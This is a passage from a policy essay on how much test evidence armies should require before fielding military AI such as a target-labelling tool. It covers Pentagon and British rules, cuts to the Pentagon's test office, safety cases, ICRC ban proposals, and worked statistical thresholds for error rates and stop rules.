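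Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI. The first deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the update will tighten or loosen the testing rules.

Other orders since then have mostly been about speed:

- New procedures for developing software with AI took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.
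- A November memo aims to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. These weapons will share the sky with friendly drones, much as Patriot shared it with friendly jets.
- The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, its planners wrote, the secretary can delegate existing powers, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

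Congress may put some of the testing rules outside the Board's authority. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would also require the test office to make sure that autonomous systems work against adaptive adversaries. In the same year, the Pentagon asked to cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

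### A smaller test office

The cuts had begun a year earlier. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate functions that were redundant or that no law required. GAO published the results in June 2026:

| | Before | After the order | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts, by area | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs overseen | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) | – |

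Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), reporting on the same audit, gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled. GAO's breakdown may leave out two directorates that Hegseth's order abolished. On either count, the office lost about half its posts or more, even after the partial recovery.

Hegseth's reasons were that an internal review had found functions that did not help get the best systems to troops quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. That is a substantial saving, but Weinberger expected to save $3 billion by cancelling the Sergeant York. One such cancellation would pay for about ten years of what Hegseth cut, before adjusting for inflation.

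The list of programs is shorter partly because of the cuts, but also because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, by GAO's breakdown, each post now covers nearly four programs, up from about three.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on programs outside their expertise and that the office lacked specialists in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because the order ended the contract with the institute that managed it. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs, but by February 2026 the office still oversaw only about one in seven of these programs. Staff warned that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid testing.

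Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but found no faulty system that had reached troops because of the cuts. That is some reassurance, but with fewer people looking, faults are also less likely to be found. The public will also find it harder to check. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in August, lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. They also wrote that by May it had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts.

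### Britain's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence takes a broader approach in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). Its rules apply to military AI in general, so they would cover a tool that recommends targets as well as a drone that attacks them. They apply from planning through use and put five ethical principles into practice, including reliability. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need higher-level approval.

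A named officer has to answer for a system after it goes into use, whereas GAO found that some American projects had no one who did. But JSP 936 is also a department's own policy, and ministers could relax it without asking Parliament. Like Directive 3000.09, it requires evidence that a system is reliable but doesn't set a minimum number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

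## How much evidence should be required before a learned system is fielded

An *evidence threshold* is the amount and kind of evidence a buyer must have before using a system for a given purpose. Neither the British nor the American rules for military AI set one.

Suppose an army wants a tool that labels vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images as military or civilian. Analysts will use the labels to list possible targets. The army decides that the tool may label at most one civilian object in 1,000 as military. It still has to decide what evidence would show that the tool meets this limit.

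### A fixed number of cases

The army could require the system to pass a test without any errors. Under the zero-failure rule, labelling 2,995 independent civilian objects correctly would rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If the army allowed one error, the test would need 4,742 objects.

The American services have no common standard for how much evidence an AI system needs before it is fielded. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service decides for itself what sample size and statistical methods are good enough. If the Air Force certified a program that predicts engine failures, the Navy would not even have to read the results before testing the program on ship turbines.

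A number chosen in advance is hard to bend afterwards. If the army plans on 2,995 cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 4,742, a tool that mislabels exactly one object in 1,000 has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. But a clean run is also a harsh test of good tools:

| Tool's true error rate | Chance of no errors in 2,995 | Chance of at most one in 4,742 |
|---|---|---|
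| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

A seller who wants to pass has to build a system much better than the standard, and the army can make the test fairer by paying for more test cases.

More seriously, the count applies only to objects like those in the test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It warns that this makes it hard to generalise from particular tests.

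### As good as the people it replaces

RAND judged self-driving cars against human drivers, and the officer who trusted Lavender more than a grieving soldier made a similar comparison. If analysts mislabel two civilian objects in 1,000 and the tool mislabels one, rejecting the tool seems to lead to more deaths.

Few armies know how often their analysts are wrong, so testers would have to measure the analysts' error rate as well as the tool's. To have an 80 percent chance of telling an error rate of one in 1,000 from one of two in 1,000, they would need about 18,500 objects labelled by the tool and as many by analysts.

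The comparison also leaves out the number of objects examined. Analysts who mislabel two in every 1,000 civilian objects make ten errors when they look at 5,000. A tool with half that error rate makes 50 errors when it looks at 50,000. The tool's errors are also more alike. If one analyst mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher, a colleague may correct it, but every copy of the tool may make that mistake about every such tanker on the same day.

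Matching the analysts is a sensible minimum. It isn't enough when the people being matched have made mistakes like those at Uruzgan and Kabul.

### A safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its safety case, the army might claim that analysts in three named provinces can use the tool without attacking more than one civilian object by mistake in a campaign. Narrower claims would support this one, for example that the tool works in snow and that analysts catch most of its errors, each with its own test results. A reader can then see which claims lack evidence.

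Pentagon testers call this an assurance case, and Courtney considers it the gold standard for approving AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Britain's JSP 936 tells developers to add AI risks to the wider safety cases they already write.

The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, is more cautious. It says AI may bring risks that are difficult to quantify in a safety case, and that it can't yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to limit what the AI can do. For example, the army could add a few lines of ordinary code that stop the system from labelling anything within 200 metres of a listed hospital as military. Engineers can read such a rule and may be able to prove mathematically that the program always follows it, but it doesn't protect a hospital missing from the list.

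A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed serious dangers. Someone should therefore have the job of looking for flaws in the safety case.

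### Release in stages

Another answer is to field the system on a small scale, watch it closely and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that an AI system that tested well can fail six months into use because the data, the enemy or the task has changed. Fielding in stages deals with this problem, which no test before fielding can solve.

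A limited release works well for software that orders spare parts, because a mechanic who receives the wrong filter will complain. But if a labelling tool marks a family's house as a barracks and a missile destroys it, the army may never learn that the label was wrong. The people in the house would also be part of a trial they hadn't agreed to. For such uses, a limited release can add to the evidence from tests but can't replace it.

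### Uses to rule out

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. It proposes a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that an ICRC official insisted the organisation does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons.

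The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict the other weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank is far less likely to change its status in that time. The ICRC also wants limits on where and for how long such a weapon operates, and a person able to switch it off.

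The case against weapons that target people rests partly on the same problem. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated, and either can happen in countless ways. A developer who staged a million surrenders and found a very low error rate would have a partial answer, because the ICRC is partly making a prediction when it says it can hardly envisage a realistic battle where such a weapon would be safe. But the ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons, and greater accuracy would not reduce that danger.

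The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how strictly "sufficiently" is read. A strict reading would cover most learned target recognition, since nobody can fully explain why such a program gave a particular answer. If a measured error rate under stated conditions counts as sufficient prediction, the ban is itself an evidence threshold, and someone still has to choose the acceptable error rate.

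Neither ban would have applied at Minab. The ICRC's paper leaves out tools that help people decide, such as Maven and Lavender, and drones that only lock on to a target a pilot has picked. A treaty is not close either. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement reached in November, which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

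Excluding a learned system from a task is easiest to defend when testing cannot show that the system is reliable enough. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Senate committee's draft defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A single error would be intolerable, and there are no real launch decisions on which to measure an error rate.

For everything else, the army needs a quantitative safety case. A limited release should follow the tests. Comparing the tool's error rate with the analysts' own is a useful check on whether the tool is worth having.

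### From tolerable harm to a tolerable rate

A standard of one error in 1,000 can still allow many errors if the army uses the tool often. If analysts run it on 50,000 civilian objects in a campaign, a tool that just meets the standard will label about 50 of them as military. If the same images contain 500 real military vehicles and the tool finds 400, about one in nine of the objects it labels as military will be civilian.

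In the worst credible error, the tool labels an occupied school or apartment block as a military building, the analysts agree, and a missile hits it. Civilians would suffer most of the harm, so the unit that wants the tool should not decide how many such errors are tolerable.

Once someone has decided, the tolerable error rate follows:

r = W / (N × m)

Here W is the number of wrong attacks that the army will tolerate, N is the number of civilian objects the tool will examine, and m is the share of wrong labels that the analysts miss. The formula assumes that the army attacks everything the analysts approve. W can't be zero, because no finite number of trials can prove a rate of zero. With W at 1 and N at 50,000:

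| Wrong labels that analysts miss | Tolerable rate for the tool | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 45,000 | About 135,000 |

The army's standard of one in 1,000 is therefore good enough only if analysts catch at least 98 percent of the tool's mistakes. To show that they do, testers would have to plant 149 varied errors and see the analysts catch every one. This is much less work than labelling another 27,000 objects, but the result is less likely to stay true, because people get tired and learn to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

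The army also needs to set a minimum share of real targets that the tool must find, because a tool that labelled everything civilian would never endanger a civilian but would also find no targets. If the tool finds 80 percent of 300 military vehicles in a test, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

### Six conditions

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the count applies. The army might allow the tool to label only daylight images of desert, farmland and cities, taken in summer and winter by two types of drone and one satellite. It might allow the use of those labels to compile lists of fixed targets but not to attack moving vehicles.

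Three kinds of terrain and two seasons make six conditions. Judging each separately takes 2,995 error-free cases per condition, or 17,970 in total. If the army instead pooled the conditions and spread 2,995 cases evenly across them, only about 500 would come from winter cities, and 500 error-free cases can't rule out an error rate of one in 170 there.

The cases must also be independent. If testers take ten objects from each image and the correlation within an image is 0.1, they need about 5,700 objects in each condition to match 2,995 independent ones.

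The army can avoid some of this testing. If it doesn't expect to fight over farmland in winter, it can leave that condition out of the envelope and block the software from labeling those images. The block has to be automatic, since a busy analyst won't remember which season the testers covered.

### Where the cases could come from

Archived imagery can supply most of the objects, provided that someone can establish what each one was. If that takes ten minutes per object, checking 17,970 objects takes about 3,000 hours, or seven and a half weeks for ten people. This would cost much less than flying thousands of sorties over a range.

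A learned system must be tested on images that weren't used to train it. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, including kinds of examples missing from the training data. But archived images cover only places the army has already photographed, so testing on them can't prove that the system will work in a country the army has never photographed, or against future camouflage.

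Simulation can fill some of the gaps. Testers could add snow to summer pictures of the same streets and run 100,000 of them overnight. This is good for finding faults, but a clean result shows only that the tool works in artificial snow. To check the simulation, testers can compare simulated and real error rates in a condition where they have plenty of real pictures. If the tool mislabels one object in 2,000 in simulated winter cities and one in 200 in real ones, the simulated cases shouldn't count towards the total. President Trump's June memorandum, published by the White House, calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if there is money for it.

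*Silent running* means running the tool on live images alongside the analysts without showing them its labels. Nobody attacks anything because of the tool, and the images have the real mix of weather, blur and unusual vehicles. A headquarters that looks at 500 civilian objects a day would reach 2,995 in six days, but all six days would be in the same season and many of the objects would be the same parked cars.

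Silent running also needs a source of correct answers. If testers investigate only the cases where the tool and the analysts disagree, they will miss every mistake that both make. In the worst case, a tool that mislabels one object in 1,000 would appear to make no errors because the analysts had mislabeled the same objects. A separate team should therefore check a random sample of the labels on which the tool and the analysts agreed, using better evidence such as reports from the ground.

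Silent running can't show how the labels would affect analysts' judgement, because the analysts never see them. A *limited release* can test this. One brigade might use the tool for a month, on 15,000 civilian objects, with a second person checking every military label before anyone acts on it. The army would learn whether analysts grow careless and whether the tool saves them time. At the permitted rate, it should expect about 15 mislabelled civilian objects. If the brigade reports none, the most likely explanation may be poor checking. A month with one brigade still can't show what will happen when ten brigades are in a hurry and the enemy has had a year to study the tool.

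### Attackers, ordinary crews and old records

Testing a system on random cases doesn't show what an enemy could do to it on purpose. The Department of Defense's manual includes data poisoning and deceptive inputs in one branch of its testing, but Courtney argues that such attacks should be a compulsory part of testing every AI model. Otherwise, the Pentagon could approve a system that works well until someone tries to fool it. He cites a judgement by the US standards agency NIST that attacks on AI currently outmatch the defences.

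The army could give a team of testers a copy of the tool and four weeks to defeat it. They would try to hide a launcher and to make an ordinary lorry look like one, since an enemy might gain if the army killed civilians or wasted a missile. The army should record how much skill and time each trick took and whether the analysts noticed it, rather than an error rate. The tool should fail the test if it can be fooled with only a tin of paint and an afternoon's work.

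Ordinary analysts should then use the tool at wartime speed, with errors planted among its labels, including some based on old images. The tool may describe a three-year-old picture correctly and still be wrong about the building today, so testers should score each label against what the object is on the day of the decision.

They should also measure how long people need to make a decision. ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after seven. Part of its evidence comes from drivers in a laboratory, who only had to understand the traffic around them, whereas an analyst may have to find out who lives in a building. Even the 20 seconds that one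 officer spent on each name Lavender produced, four times ARI's minimum, would not be enough for that.

### One version at a time

The results belong to the version that the army tested, with the settings it had at the time. The Department of Defense's manual requires program managers to decide in advance what will trigger new testing after fielding. It also wants testers to support ways of detecting changes in the data and of returning to an earlier version if performance drops. For the labelling tool, the triggers might be:

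- retraining, or any change to the model's parameters
- a different confidence score for reporting an object as military
- a new camera, region or season
- new enemy camouflage or decoys
- a new purpose, such as guiding drones instead of helping analysts

The last two are easy to miss because the software stays the same.

If the army takes a new version every month and fully retests each one on fresh cases, it will need about 216,000 cases a year. It can save most of that work by first running each version on the old cases, which takes only hours, and comparing its answers one by one with the previous version's. It can then use fresh cases mainly to test whatever changed.

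Developers can learn to pass a test they take often, even if they see only the score. An unacceptable version can also pass by luck. If each of 20 such versions has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The army should limit the number of attempts and reserve some test cases for the final decision.

### The evaluator and the stop rule

Someone with no stake in the sale should hold those cases and judge the results. ARI wants sellers to prove that a system is robust and open to human oversight before they win a contract, and to record the evidence in a *model card*, a short document listing a model's intended uses, training data and known weaknesses. Requiring proof before the contract is wise, because the Sergeant York showed how hard it is to stop buying a system. But because the seller fills in the card, the error rates on it should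 come from cases that the seller has never seen.

The army also needs a *stop rule*, written before fielding, that says which results will suspend the tool's use. Suppose that a separate team checks the labels of 1,000 civilian objects every week, and the army suspends the tool if four or more are wrong. The rule behaves differently depending on how bad the tool has become:

| True error rate | Chance of suspension in a given week |
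|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the permitted rate) | 2% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 99% |

Under this rule, the team will notice a sudden collapse at once but may take weeks to notice a modest decline, so it should also watch the running total. If a wrong label leads to even one attack on a school or hospital, the tool should be suspended immediately, whatever the average. Someone other than the commander whose target list depends on the tool should have the authority to suspend it.

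### From spare parts to weapons release

An army that demanded 17,970 cases from every program would waste most of the effort. Courtney proposes three tiers of certification. Office tools such as chatbots and document summarizers would get an automated check within 72 hours. Programs that support a mission, such as logistics software and aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review that builds on approval by another service. Autonomous weapons and targeting tools would need a full assurance case.

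The principle is right, but the categories are open to dispute, so the tier should depend on what people do with the output. A seller could describe the labelling tool as an aid to intelligence analysis and get the 15-day review. A language model that summarises documents would get the 72-hour check, even if the documents were about a building a commander was about to attack.

The top tier also has a gap, because it relies on the Pentagon's manual, which doesn't yet cover generative AI such as the language model in Maven. Directive 3000.09 doesn't fill the gap because it has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

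Illustrative thresholds might look like this:

| Use | Worst credible error | Rate to rule out | Error-free cases per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering spare parts | A vehicle waits for a part | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Sorting images for analysts, with no link to targeting | Analysts overlook something | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Labels for target lists | An attack on civilians after a careless review | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
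| Weapon that attacks without approval | An attack on civilians with no review | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For the last row, covering six conditions would take about 180,000 cases, many of which would have to come from the weapon's own sensors. An army that can't collect that many should limit the weapon to uses for which it can collect enough. According to the ICRC, armies already limit autonomous weapons in a similar way, mostly using them against missiles, radars and ships, where no civilians are present and an operator is watching. A gun that defends a warship in the open ocean needs to recognise far fewer things than a drone searching a town.

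### An urgent exception

In a war, the army may want the labelling tool next week. If there are too few analysts to find the launchers firing at a city, waiting three months for 17,970 cases could lead to more deaths than the tool's errors would.

The Pentagon has started to record the risks of such waiting. A November memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to log any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. These records would be more useful alongside an equally careful log of errors. The Senate committee's bill would create one, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

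An exception should still require a test, but with fewer cases. Five people could check 299 civilian objects from the actual battlefield in about ten hours each. If the tool labelled all of them correctly, the army could rule out an error rate above 1 percent in that one condition. At 1 percent, the tool would mislabel 50 of 5,000 objects, as many as the full standard allows in 50,000. So the army could use the tool at once on a tenth as many objects and raise the limit as more results came in.

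The analysts would still need time to check each military label against recent evidence, and the stop rule would still apply. Someone outside the unit should spend a day trying to fool the tool. A named officer should sign a statement listing what nobody has tested.

The permission should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that a temporary shortcut doesn't become normal practice. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a provision requiring the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the rules on autonomous weapons, and to give the reason and expected duration. The same notice would also work for a targeting tool, and any request for an extension should include the test results and error log.
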